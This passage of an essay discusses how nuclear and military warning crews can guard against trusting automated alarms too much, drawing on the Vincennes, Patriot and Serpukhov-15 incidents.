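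More time helps if somebody uses it to examine the evidence. The captain of the *Vincennes* declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which gave his crew time to check. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat, and nobody corrected the altitude report. A warning centre would need one person whose only task during an alarm is to test the evidence that an attack is under way.

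That person also needs sensor data that have not passed through the program, in a form that is quick to read. The large screens on the *Vincennes* could not show changes in altitude, so officers had to check another console. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Software of this kind does not judge whether an attack is real, but it would have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing, which contradicted the crew's story.

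The rules and the training have to give crews permission to doubt a warning. The duty officer who alerted the bombers in June 1980 had no such permission. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted crews to train with confusing scenarios that contained "unbriefed surprises". For nuclear warning teams, these should include both convincing false alarms and real attacks that look doubtful. Teams need both because they would learn to accept warnings if every alarm in training were an attack, or to reject them if every surprise were a false alarm.

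Another safeguard is to let the officer record a judgement before seeing the program's. With only three minutes, two people working at the same time may be quicker, one with the program's verdict and one without it. The specialists who watched for missiles separately at Serpukhov-15 worked in nearly this way, but under their instructions the computer's answer outranked theirs.
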